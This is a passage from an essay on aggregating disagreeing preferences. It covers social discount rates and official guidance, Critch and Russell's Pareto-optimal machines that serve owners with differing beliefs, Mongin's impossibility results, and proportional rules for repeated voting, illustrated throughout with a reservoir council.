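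The distinction affects the numbers, even for forecasts. Freeman and Groom showed, as Drupp and colleagues note, that the right weights depend on which kind of disagreement the answers reflect. Suppose twenty economists forecast the same return, ten say 1% and ten say 7%, and their errors are independent. Their average of 4% is much more reliable than any single answer, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Averaging the discount factors over the narrower range implied by that error gives a discount rate of about 3.8% for a century. Weitzman's 1.7% would be right only if we learned nothing new by asking more people. When people disagree about values, asking more of them doesn't narrow the range, because the council has to deal with the spread of opinion itself.

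One can still defend averaging as a compromise when the disagreement is about values. The council would add up the two views of the future with equal weights, as a utilitarian adds up utilities. But it must then justify those weights. Weitzman's method gives both views the same weight for a benefit today. If the council instead scales each view so that a benefit of 1 every year forever has the same total value, the 7% view gets about 87% of the weight. The rate for a century is then about 3% instead of 1.7%, and the council would no longer line the reservoir.

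A council that is unsure about returns can revise its plan as it learns what they are. If it is instead averaging conflicting values, it learns nothing by waiting, but it may still abandon its plan if it starts again with equal weights, as the hotel's manager did.

Given this objection, the council shouldn't treat Weitzman's average as a neutral answer to an ethical dispute, but it could still use the average as a compromise. It would be better to separate the empirical questions from the ethical ones first. The council could pool forecasts of growth, where evidence can help, and bargain only over δ and the ethical part of η.

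### Planners who may change their minds

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), Antony Millner considers planners who disagree about values but admit that they may change their minds. Each planner gives some weight to the views they might hold later. Millner shows that all such planners agree on the long-run discount rate, even though they have different theories of what society should aim for.

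In a simplified example with invented numbers, one planner discounts at 1% and another at 7%, and each has a 1% chance every year of adopting the other's rate. Each discounts the coming year at their current rate and values everything after that as they expect to value it next year. For benefits more than a century away, both then discount each additional year at just under 2%.

The planners agree on that rate but still disagree about the reservoir. The first values the council's million at about 183,000 and the second at about 30,000, so only the first would pay for the lining. Still, their valuations now differ by a factor of six, down from about 320. The long-run rate also depends on how often people change their minds. If the chance of a change is 5% a year, the long-run rate rises to about 3.2%.

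Millner's proposal suits ethical disagreement better than Weitzman's because it doesn't assume there is a true rate that the experts are uncertain about. But it only works if people have some doubt about their own views. Someone who is certain that all generations count equally has no reason to give weight to views they never expect to hold, and a council can't require them to be less certain.

### What the disagreement does to climate policy

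Another way to deal with the experts' views is to see which policies each view supports. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues did this in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), using DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, to calculate the best policy separately for different experts' answers on pure time preference and η.

About three quarters of the experts' views led to a policy that kept warming within 2°C, and about a third led to one that kept it within 1.5°C. In Nordhaus's own version of the model, warming reached about 3.5°C by 2100. The difference comes partly from ethics and partly from Hänsel and colleagues' updates to the model's climate science and damage estimates.

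Experts who disagree about δ can therefore agree on a target, much as they can accept the same rate. In 2023 Nesje, Drupp, Freeman and Groom extended the comparison to philosophers and reported their finding in the title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This agreement is useful to a government that has to choose a target but not a philosophy. However, two experts who both support the 2°C target can still disagree about how fast to cut emissions, and about a quarter of the economists' views did not support even that target.

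### Official rates

Governments have to publish a figure anyway. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the British guidance on assessing public projects. For many years its rate was 3.5%, the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth with η at 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury used lower rates for more distant effects: 3% for years 31 to 75 of a project and 2.5% after that.

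Freeman and Groom (2026), who wrote the survey with two others, later reviewed this rate for the Treasury. Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* recommends 3%. They cut the growth forecast to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and left δ at 0.5%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points because rare economic disasters could leave future people much poorer, which gave 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, a new survey and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2%. They then added 1 percentage point because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy.

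The University of York (2026) reports that the government has lowered the headline rate to 3%, and the Treasury updated its guidance on discounting on 28 October 2026. Freeman and Groom's full schedule also falls over time, mainly because long-run growth is uncertain. Using their schedule would raise the value of the council's million from about 51,000 under the old schedule to 78,000, which is still too little to pay for the lining.

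The new figures mix facts and values, but the review makes it fairly easy to tell them apart. Slower growth is a fact, while an η of 1.25 is partly a judgment about fairness. Freeman and Groom also apply this η to people alive today, so a gain to someone with half another person's income counts 2.4 times as much. They want the Treasury to stop recalculating the value of very long projects with δ set to zero. Instead, officials would publish the undiscounted benefits for each period so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately. This would simplify the guidance, but readers would no longer see whether a project's approval depends on δ.

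In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Its 2003 version used discount rates of 3% and 7%. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the 3% rate was for effects on consumption and the 7% rate for effects on investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new rate fell to 1.1% for distant effects, and the government was to update it every three years.

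Agencies began using the revision for proposed rules in March 2024 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). Less than a year later, in early 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* instructed the budget office to revoke it and bring back the earlier version. The rates for regulations went back to 3% and 7%. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, did the same for the guidance on federal programmes, restoring a 1992 version whose standard rate is 7%.

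The 2023 revision partly reflected changes in interest rates over the previous twenty years. But new evidence about growth or returns can't explain why the government dropped it so soon. E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* describes a political dispute in which the revision had supported Biden's campaign against climate change and conservatives celebrated its end. The change of government was enough to reverse the result for a project like the reservoir lining, which would have passed at the 2% rate but fails at both of the restored rates.

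## When stakeholders disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires everybody to use the same probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) drop that requirement and ask how a machine should act for people who expect different things to happen. In their main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They know each other's views and still disagree.

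The robot could cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each of them. Or it could in effect let them bet on the colour, giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each value this second plan at 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer it to sharing.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this plan. By the time it acts, it has seen the cake, and nobody has any doubt left about the colour. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot's options are worth:

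- 30r if it gives Alice everything
- 20 if it shares the cake
- 30(1 − r) if it gives Bob everything

The colour doesn't affect any of these values. The robot gives Alice the whole cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits it between them if r is between those values. If r is exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice are equally good, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Bob would then never get more than half the cake, so he couldn't expect more than 20. The same is true for Alice if r is 1/3, so no fixed weights give both of them 27.

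### How the weights change

Critch and Russell prove that when each stakeholder judges policies by their own beliefs, each stakeholder's weight under any Pareto-optimal policy changes with what the decision-maker observes.

The first step compares whole policies before anything has happened. The decision-maker can toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, so if it can achieve two pairs of expected utilities for Alice and Bob, it can also achieve any average of them. On a graph, the achievable pairs therefore form a region with no dents, and every point on its upper-right edge is the best one for some pair of weights. So a Pareto-optimal policy maximises

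w₁E₁(U₁) + w₂E₂(U₂)

where Alice's expected utility uses her probabilities and Bob's uses his.

The second step splits this total according to what the decision-maker might observe. To get her expected utility, Alice takes each possible observation, multiplies its probability by the utility she would expect after it, and adds up the results. An observation o therefore contributes

w₁P₁(o)E₁(U₁ | o) + w₂P₂(o)E₂(U₂ | o)

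Finally, because a policy can choose a separate action for each observation, it maximizes the total by maximizing each observation's contribution. After observing o, the decision-maker therefore acts as if each stakeholder's weight had been multiplied by the probability that person had given to o, so that Alice's weight is w₁P₁(o) and Bob's is w₂P₂(o).

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 when rescaled to sum to 1. Giving Alice the cake is now worth 27, sharing it 20 and giving it to Bob 3, so the robot gives it to Alice. If Alice and Bob each held the same opinion about a second cake as about the first, another red one would raise Alice's weight to about 99%. A green one would make the weights equal again, and the robot would share that cake.

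Small disagreements may not lead to a bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still share. Both would prefer sharing, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each.

When stakeholders give the same probability to everything that happens, the ratio of their weights never changes, which is Harsanyi's case. When their probabilities differ, the ratio changes depending on which events occur. Differences in patience also change the ratio over time, but the council can calculate that change in advance.

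At the reservoir, how the weights change also depends on what the council does. Suppose the fishers are 95% sure that storing water will refill a low reservoir, while the farmers put the chance at 20%, and the two groups start with equal weights. If the council stores water and the reservoir refills, the fishers' share of the weight rises to 83%. If it doesn't refill, their share falls to 6%. But if the council releases water, both groups expect the reservoir to stay low, and when it does, their weights remain equal. The council can therefore delay any shift in the weights by continuing to release water.

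The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, explains that the decision-maker acts as if it were unsure whether Alice's beliefs and utilities are correct or Bob's are. This is a mathematical fiction, since a red cake is no evidence that Alice deserves more cake. But Critch suggests that someone whose mind worked this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

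### A robot on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the idea on a simulated robot that crosses a grid one square at a time. The first stakeholder wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ground is slippery, so that one move in five takes the robot to the wrong square.

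On firm ground, the robot set off towards goal 2 but went to goal 1 instead after eight successful moves in a row. The second stakeholder had given each success a probability of 0.8, so the eight successes multiplied that stakeholder's weight by about 0.17, while the first stakeholder's weight stayed the same. On slippery ground, the first move failed. The first stakeholder had considered failure impossible, so their weight fell to zero and no later observation could restore it. The robot then headed for goal 2.

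Desai and colleagues also examined when the losing stakeholder would notice that they had lost. At each step, they ran 100 simulations based on the loser's beliefs to estimate how much reward that person still expected. When the ground was firm, the second stakeholder stayed hopeful until the robot turned, presumably because they believed the ground was slippery and kept expecting the robot to slip. When the ground was slippery, the first stakeholder lost hope after one move.

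Once a party loses its bet, it has a reason to leave the agreement. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts may help negotiations only if people still honour them after losing.

The experiment shows that the formula can be applied to a small planning problem. It involved no people, so it can't show whether people would accept the results. One conference referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that they would, because people often prefer a fairer outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The referee also thought that people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

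The method can reward owners for misreporting their beliefs, although another referee hoped it would encourage honesty, since accurate beliefs gain weight. In the cake example, suppose the robot starts with equal weights whatever its owners report, Bob is honest, and Alice claims to be only 50% sure of red. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1 and Alice gets all of it. If it is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves her with 36% of the weight, just enough for half the cake. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 from lying and 27 from honesty. Bob expects only 18, less than the 20 he would get if they always split the cake. Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs among the problems still to solve.

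### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A deeper objection to the cake bet is that, whatever the colour, it produces a total utility of 30, while sharing produces 40. Alice and Bob both choose the bet only because each expects to win.

The duel mentioned at the start has the same structure. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives each man a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for no duel and −5 for losing, which is fatal. A man prefers to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure he will win, so each expects a utility of at least 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from fighting and wants to duel.

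But one of them will die, and the total will be −4 whoever wins. A decision-maker that gives the men equal weight would let them fight if it used each man's own beliefs, but not if it used any single probability for both of them.

Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin argues that a preference alone is not a reason for a social decision. A decision-maker acting for others needs reasons, and one who respects those people should draw on theirs. The duellists' reasons contradict each other, so the decision-maker can't accept both. Mongin doesn't assume that anybody is irrational, because two people can each have a good case for beliefs that can't both be true.

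He distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that whatever people unanimously decide should happen. I think this distinction is the best defence of the cake bet. Alice and Bob have signed a contract about their own cake, and the robot's job is to carry it out whether or not it was wise. A council that manages a valley's water is in a different position, because some of the people who would bear the loss never agreed to a bet.

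### Mongin's impossibility theorem

The Pareto principle requires a decision-maker to respect every unanimous preference. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995, 1998) showed that if people's beliefs differ, a decision-maker who follows this principle while using one set of probabilities and one utility function has to be dictatorial, following one person's preferences and ignoring everyone else's. Nakamura (2026) summarises these results in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*

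An example in which each stakeholder cares about something that affects nobody else shows why. Suppose Alice cares which music plays in her house and Bob does not. A bet on the cake's colour would improve her music by 1 if the cake is red and worsen it by 5 if it is green. Alice thinks the cake is red with probability 0.9, so the bet is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to her. Bob is indifferent, so by the strong Pareto principle the decision-maker must favour the bet. But if the decision-maker thought red and green equally likely and gave Alice's music a weight of 1, it would value the bet at −2, which would violate the principle.

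It has to give red a probability of 90% to agree with Alice about every bet of this kind, and 10% to agree with Bob about bets that affect only him. It can't do both, so either Alice or Bob must have a weight of zero.

Critch and Russell's robot avoids the theorem because it uses Alice's beliefs to calculate her utility and Bob's to calculate his, rather than a single set of probabilities. Its behaviour alone looks odd, because it gives more weight to Alice's cake when the cake is red, although Alice likes both colours equally.

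Gilboa and colleagues worry about the political use of the theorem. If no rule can represent everyone, a government that won by a narrow majority might feel free to ignore the minority. They respond by keeping a single set of probabilities and weakening the Pareto principle.

### Which agreements should count

In Gilboa and colleagues' version, unanimity matters only when stakeholders agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. If all of them are indifferent between two such options, the decision-maker must be indifferent too.

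This condition holds exactly when the decision-maker's utility function is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. The result about utilities comes from Harsanyi. For probabilities, suppose everybody gives a wet winter a 50% chance. They are then indifferent between receiving a prize after a wet winter and receiving it after a dry one, so the decision-maker must be indifferent too, and must also give a wet winter 50%. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to every other event.

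The condition doesn't guarantee that anyone's weight is positive, but further conditions can. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, the decision-maker gives red a probability of 50% and always shares the cake. The decision-maker would also reject the duel as a choice for society. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the men must not fight. The drawback is that the robot refuses a plan that both its owners asked for.

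Because the weights on beliefs are separate from the weights on utilities, the council can care equally about farmers and fishers while relying mostly on whichever group predicts the river better. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had already argued for averaging experts' probabilities and utilities separately, even though the result may contradict a preference all the experts share.

But this version ignores many harmless agreements. Suppose farmers and fishers both want a flood wall that is worth building if the yearly chance of a flood is above 5%. The farmers think the chance is 10% and the fishers think it is 40%. Both have a good reason to build, but their unanimity doesn't count because they disagree about the probability.

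Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013) proposes counting a unanimous preference only if some single belief would justify it for everyone. Any chance above 5% justifies the wall for both groups. No shared belief justifies the cake bet, because Alice gains from it only if the chance of red is above 2/3 and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Differences in taste can still justify a trade, since tastes, unlike beliefs, cannot be mistaken. Billot and Qu's *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021) makes a related proposal, which counts only agreements that hold under beliefs society can consider reasonable. The paper proves that this is equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately.

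Even an agreement about probabilities may be misleading. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation*, object that the 2004 condition can conflict with what everyone would prefer if they pooled their private information. Suppose the reservoir is low because of a drought, a leak or a diversion upstream. The fishers have inspected the dam and ruled out a leak, and the farmers have walked the river and ruled out a diversion. Each group considers its two remaining explanations equally likely:

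| Cause | Fishers | Farmers | Average | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Leak | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Diversion | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Each group would gain 3 from a rationing scheme in a drought and lose 3 otherwise. Both groups are indifferent to the scheme, so under the 2004 condition the council must be indifferent too. Yet together the groups know enough to be sure the scheme is worthwhile. Pivato and Tchouante point out that a planner who knows the stakeholders' beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows what each has ruled out. The council should therefore pool the groups' information before it averages their opinions.

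### When somebody's weight must be zero

Mongin's theorem assumes that everybody has exact probabilities. In 2016, Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon studied whether vaguer beliefs would leave more room for agreement. In their model, each person has a set of probabilities they find plausible, and judges one option at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under all of them. Nakamura explains that, under the ordinary Pareto principle, the decision-maker can then use only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight finds plausible. If no probability is plausible to everyone, somebody must have a weight of zero.

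Nakamura extends the result to people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person attaches a penalty to every possible set of odds, which is zero for the most plausible and larger for the less plausible. They judge option f at least as good as option g if, under any odds p,

expected utility of f + penalty for p ≥ expected utility of g

So f can do somewhat worse than g under implausible odds and still pass.

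Nakamura assumes that each person cares about something that leaves everyone else indifferent, as with Alice's music. He proves that the Pareto principle then requires the decision-maker's penalty for any odds to be at least as large as each person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight. The decision-maker gives a penalty of zero to the odds they find most plausible, so everyone with a positive weight must also give those odds a penalty of zero. If no odds are most plausible to all stakeholders, the decision-maker has to ignore someone.

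This makes the problem much worse. Suppose the fishers think a 60% chance of refilling the reservoir is most plausible, the farmers think 59% is, and both take anything from 30% to 90% seriously. If the 2016 model used that range as each group's set of probabilities, the sets would overlap and the council could take both groups into account. In Nakamura's model, the council must ignore one group because their most plausible estimates differ by one percentage point. This holds even though he allows the decision-maker's preferences to be incomplete and inconsistent in ways that expected utility theory forbids.

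Any sensible council would split the difference, so I take the result as a reason to give up the ordinary Pareto principle rather than ignore the farmers. The right replacement in this setting is less clear. Danan and colleagues avoid the problem by counting unanimity only between options on which people's tastes agree, but Nakamura explains why this does not work in his model. He leaves open whether some other reasonable weakening of the principle would work.

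### Losing influence for a bad forecast

The main argument for shifting weights is that stakeholders agree to them in advance, but they agree because they expect different things. Before the cake arrives, Alice and Bob each expect to end up with 82% of the weight on average. At least one of them must be wrong, and the agreement depends on that mistake going uncorrected until it is too late to back out.

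If the farmers misjudge the river, the council has a good reason to trust their next forecast less, but not to care less about their harvest. With shifting weights, the council does both, so farmers who are wrong about water levels can lose their say in how to share the water. The people who lose influence this way may also be those who could not afford measurements or advice.

Luck also affects the weights, though less over time. Suppose storing water refills the reservoir half the time, and one stakeholder puts the chance at 50% while another puts it at 95%. If it refills the first time, the overconfident stakeholder gets 66% of the weight, but after five successes and five failures, that stakeholder has only about 0.02%. The better forecaster gains weight in the long run, but a council may make its most important decision in the first year.

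Critch also wants each party to expect at least as much as they would get without an agreement, because Pareto optimality alone would allow a policy that serves only Alice. This requirement protects people when they agree to the bet, but it doesn't help whoever loses. Alice and Bob could limit the stakes by sharing every second cake and betting on the others. Each would then expect 23.5 per cake instead of 27, and the loser would still get something.

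### Whose evidence to use

Sometimes the decision-maker knows more than the stakeholders. Suppose all the farmers believe that storing refills a low reservoir only one time in five, so they want the council to release water every year. That policy is worth 40 to them if the reservoir starts low. The council's records show that storing works three times in five, which makes releasing when full and storing when low worth about 50 to them. If the council does as the farmers ask, they lose about a fifth of that value.

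The farmers want water for their crops and favor releasing only because they are mistaken about how to get it, which is a strong argument for using the records. But if the council may overrule a unanimous vote whenever it claims to have better evidence, it can overrule any vote.

The council should therefore publish its records before it decides. Doing so may resolve many disagreements, and those that remain will at least be informed. Critch and Russell's theorem similarly assumes that stakeholders know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own. Critch adds that when one party has seen something the other has not, it might trade that information for more weight in the decision.

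If some farmers still reject the records, I think the council should use the best evidence that outsiders can check and leave the farmers' weight unchanged. Stakeholders who are confident in their own forecasts could still bet their own shares of the water with each other.

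## Fair shares across repeated votes

People who agree about the facts and are equally patient may still want different things, and when the same vote keeps coming up, the same people can lose it every time. Suppose the reservoir can host rowing or fishing on Saturdays, but not both, because the boats scare the fish. Of its five regular users, three always want rowing and two always want fishing. Neither activity affects the water, so one Saturday's choice doesn't change what is possible on the next. If the council follows the majority, the rowers get all 52 Saturdays in a year. The same two people always lose, unlike in Anscombe's paradox, where the losing side changes from issue to issue.

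### The majoritarian's answer

A defender of majority rule can reply that nobody has cheated the anglers. Everyone has one equal vote each Saturday. If three people wanting to row was a good enough reason last week, it still is this week.

Majority rule, which chooses the option with the most support in every round, also gives the highest possible total number of approvals, as Teh (2026) notes in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*. Over five Saturdays, rowing every time gives three people five good days each, or 15 in all. Rowing on three Saturdays and fishing on two gives 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13.

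But this total counts a rower's fifth good Saturday as much as an angler's first. The anglers also have no influence, since the council would make the same choices if they stayed at home. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) worry that people in this position will stop taking part. Even a fixed group of 51% would be large enough to decide every vote.

Majority rule is easier to defend when majorities shift, because most people then win some of the time. It is also easier to defend when the disagreement is about a fact. If two of five council members think a cracked dam is safe, the council shouldn't act on their view two years in every five. The case for sharing decisions is strongest when people have lasting differences of taste or interest.

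### Perpetual voting and its three axioms

Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting in 2020 as a model of such repeated decisions. In each round, every voter approves one or more of the options, and the rule chooses one of them. It may use all the ballots and decisions so far, but it knows nothing about future rounds. A voter wins a round if they approve the option chosen. Lackner proposed three axioms:

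- Bounded dry spells. There is a limit, which depends only on the number of voters, on how many rounds in a row anyone can lose.
- Independence of uncontroversial decisions. Suppose we add a round in which exactly one option has everybody's approval. The rule chooses that option, and its other decisions stay the same. Otherwise, somebody could change the results by padding the agenda.
- Simple proportionality. Suppose there are as many rounds as voters, the options never change, and each voter always approves the same single option. Each option must then win as many rounds as it has supporters.

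In the reservoir case, simple proportionality requires three days of rowing and two of fishing in every first five Saturdays. One way to get there is to give each voter a weight of 1/(1 + past wins) and choose the option whose supporters have the highest total weight:

| Saturday | Rowers' total weight | Anglers' total weight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Rowing |
| 2 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Fishing |
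| 3 | 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 2 × ½ = 1 | Rowing |
| 4 | 3 × ⅓ = 1 | 2 × ½ = 1 | Tie, say rowing |
| 5 | 3 × ¼ = 0.75 | 2 × ½ = 1 | Fishing |

If fishing won the tie, rowing would win on the fifth Saturday, so the split is three to two either way.

This rule fails the other two axioms. Suppose that before the first Saturday in the table, all five people agree to spend two days cleaning up the shore. Everyone then starts with two wins and a weight of ⅓. Rowing wins the next vote by 1 to 0.67 and the one after by 0.75 to 0.67. The anglers therefore lose their second Saturday because of two decisions that nobody disputed.

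Dry spells can also be very long. Suppose one of the five is happy with anything for 100 weeks, while the other four split two against two. She wins 100 times and the others 50 times each. If she then takes up fishing and the other four all want to row, her weight is 1/101 against their combined 4/51, and she has to wait 353 Saturdays, nearly seven years, for the weights to be equal. Over the whole period she still wins 22% of the time, which is about right for one person in five. The rule keeps long-run totals fair but does not spread the wins evenly over time.

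### Counting only wins or only losses

Lackner and Maly asked how simple a rule can be while still meeting the axioms. They studied rules in which a voter's weight depends only on how often that voter has won, and rules in which it depends only on how often that voter has lost. Neither kind can limit the length of dry spells, and no rule of either kind meets more than one of the three axioms.

Lackner and Maly prove that no rule based only on losses is simply proportional, and this includes rules that give people more weight the more they have lost. Suppose the reservoir has ten users. Five want rowing, and the other five each want something different that nobody else likes. Over ten Saturdays, a simply proportional rule would let rowing win five times and each of the other activities once. Now suppose each person's weight is 1 plus their number of losses. Rowing starts with 5 points against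 1 for each other activity, so the other users need four losses just to tie. When one of them wins, all five rowers gain weight and rowing rises to 10 points, so the next one needs nine losses to tie. Rowing therefore wins at least eight of the ten Saturdays.

Changing the formula for the weights doesn't help. If weights grew much faster than losses, one person facing a large united group would win too often, and if they grew much more slowly, two people facing such a group would win too rarely. The weights therefore have to grow roughly in line with losses, but then some people outside the groups miss their turn when the groups are large enough.

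Rules based on wins can do better. Let wₓ be a voter's weight after x wins. Lackner and Maly show that such a rule is simply proportional exactly when, for all whole numbers x and y,

x × wₓ < (y + 1) × w_y

The left side is the total weight of x people who have already won the x rounds due to them, and the right side is the total weight of y + 1 people who have won only y rounds and are still owed one. The condition therefore ensures that the group still owed a round wins the vote. With weights of 1/(1 + wins), the left side is always below 1 and the right side is exactly 1, so the condition holds. Weights of 1/(1 + 2 × wins) also satisfy it.

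But if the number of rounds can differ from the number of voters, only the first of these survives. Lackner and Maly prove that if a win-based rule always gives each bloc at least its share, rounded down, it makes the same choices as the rule in the table. When opinions never change, that rule is the same as the D'Hondt method, a standard way to divide parliamentary seats among parties.

### A rule that meets all three

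According to Lackner and Maly, one more complicated rule, Perpetual Consensus, meets all three axioms. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each round everyone gains 1, and the winners split a charge equal to the number of voters, which is 5 in this case:

| Saturday | Each rower's weight | Each angler's weight | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 2 | Rowing |
| 2 | ⅓ | 2 | 1 and 4 | Fishing |
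| 3 | 1⅓ | ½ | 4 and 1 | Rowing |
| 4 | ⅔ | 1½ | 2 and 3 | Fishing |
| 5 | 1⅔ | 0 | 5 and 0 | Rowing |

After the fifth Saturday everyone is back at 1 and the cycle starts again.

A unanimous decision normally changes nothing, because each person gains 1 and loses 1 in weight. But the formula as Lackner and Maly print it subtracts weight only from winners whose weight is above zero. On the fifth Saturday the anglers have a weight of exactly 0, so a unanimous decision then would subtract weight only from the rowers and would later turn a rowing day into a fishing day. To meet the axiom in full, the rule would have to subtract weight from everyone in a unanimous round.

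The axioms are also weak. Suppose the five users take turns, with one choosing alone each week. This rota is simply proportional, and nobody waits more than four Saturdays between wins, which is the best guarantee any rule can give. But it ignores the other four ballots, even if those four people agree.

### How many losses are unavoidable

A rule that prevents long losing streaks can still let someone lose most of the time, for example by giving them a win only one round in nine. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, asked whether a rule can keep everyone's total number of losses small. It can't if two people want opposite things every round, because one of them must lose at least half the time. The paper therefore assumes a limit on how often voters conflict. With two options, the conflict number C is the largest number of rounds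 in which any one pair of voters has no option that both approve.

Majority rule does badly even when C is 1. Suppose 105 people vote on whether to row or fish on each of 52 Saturdays. One person can't stand rowing. Each week, a different two of the others can't stand fishing, and everyone else is happy with both. No pair conflicts more than once, but rowing wins by one vote every Saturday, so the same person loses 52 times. Giving priority to the most disappointed person each week doesn't work either. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that a rule of that kind can still leave somebody losing half of all rounds.

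They prove that, when there are two options, some rule can keep everyone's losses over T rounds down to about √(T × C), apart from factors that grow very slowly. If C is small, each person's share of lost rounds shrinks towards zero. The proof gives no practical way to compute such a rule, but they also describe a usable one with a somewhat weaker guarantee, under which losses grow roughly as T to the power of two thirds. This second rule multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed number slightly above 1 each time that voter loses, and then chooses the option that adds least to the total weight.

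No rule can do much better than the square root. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people and 10,000 rounds. In each round, one member of the first group objects to the first option and one member of the second group objects to the second, with every possible pair appearing exactly once. The rule must choose one of the two options in at least 5,000 rounds. Only 100 people ever object to that option, so at least one of them loses 50 or more times.

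This result helps people who mostly agree. The rowers and anglers disagree every week, so they still need a way to share the losses.

### Groups that form and dissolve

Simple proportionality covers only voters whose opinions never change. In practice, people agree on one issue and disagree on the next, and nobody can list the groups in advance. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) therefore studies guarantees that apply to every possible group of voters. Some of these guarantees come from earlier work by Laurent Bulteau and others.

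A group agrees in a round if there is an option that all its members approve. Suppose a group S contains |S| of the n voters and agrees in k rounds. Its entitlement is

k × |S| / n, rounded down

For example, a quarter of the voters who agree in 12 rounds are entitled to three. The three main axioms differ in what the group must receive:

- Justified representation (JR). If the entitlement is at least 1, some member wins at least one round.
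- Proportional justified representation (PJR). The number of rounds in which at least one member wins is no smaller than the entitlement. Different members may win different rounds.
- Extended justified representation (EJR). At least one member personally wins as many rounds as the entitlement.

Each axiom also has a weak version, which protects only groups that agree in every round.

AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which PJR and EJR differ. Five friends go out together once a week for five weeks. Friends 1, 2 and 3 would always enjoy the cinema, though they also like other things. Friends 4 and 5 agree on an amusement park in the first three weeks and on nothing after that. The first three friends are 60% of the group and agree in all five weeks, so they are entitled to 3 weeks. The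 other two are 40% of the group and agree in three weeks, so they are entitled to 1.2 weeks, rounded down to 1.

| Week | First plan | Who likes it | Second plan | Who likes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cinema | 1, 2, 3 | Amusement park | 4, 5 |
| 2 | Karaoke | 1 | Cinema | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | Pool | 2, 3 | Amusement park | 4, 5 |
| 4 | Golf | 4 | Cinema | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | Bowling | 5 | Cinema | 1, 2, 3 |

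The first plan satisfies PJR because at least one of the first three friends is happy in each of three weeks. But none of them is happy more than twice, so the plan fails EJR. The second plan satisfies both axioms and gives the friends 13 good evenings in total instead of 8. A plan can therefore satisfy PJR while making little use of what a group's members agree on.

EJR promises the full entitlement to only one member because promising it to all of them is impossible in general. Suppose Ana shares one hobby with Ben, another with Cal and a third with Dee, and the four of them have two evenings. Each pair that includes Ana is half the group, so each is entitled to one evening. But no two of Ben, Cal and Dee share a hobby, so two evenings can't please all three. Ana can enjoy both evenings, which is enough for EJR because she belongs to every entitled pair.

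### Three ways to share the rounds

Chandak and colleagues adapt three rules originally designed for electing committees. All three give the rowers three Saturdays and the anglers two, but they need different information about the future.

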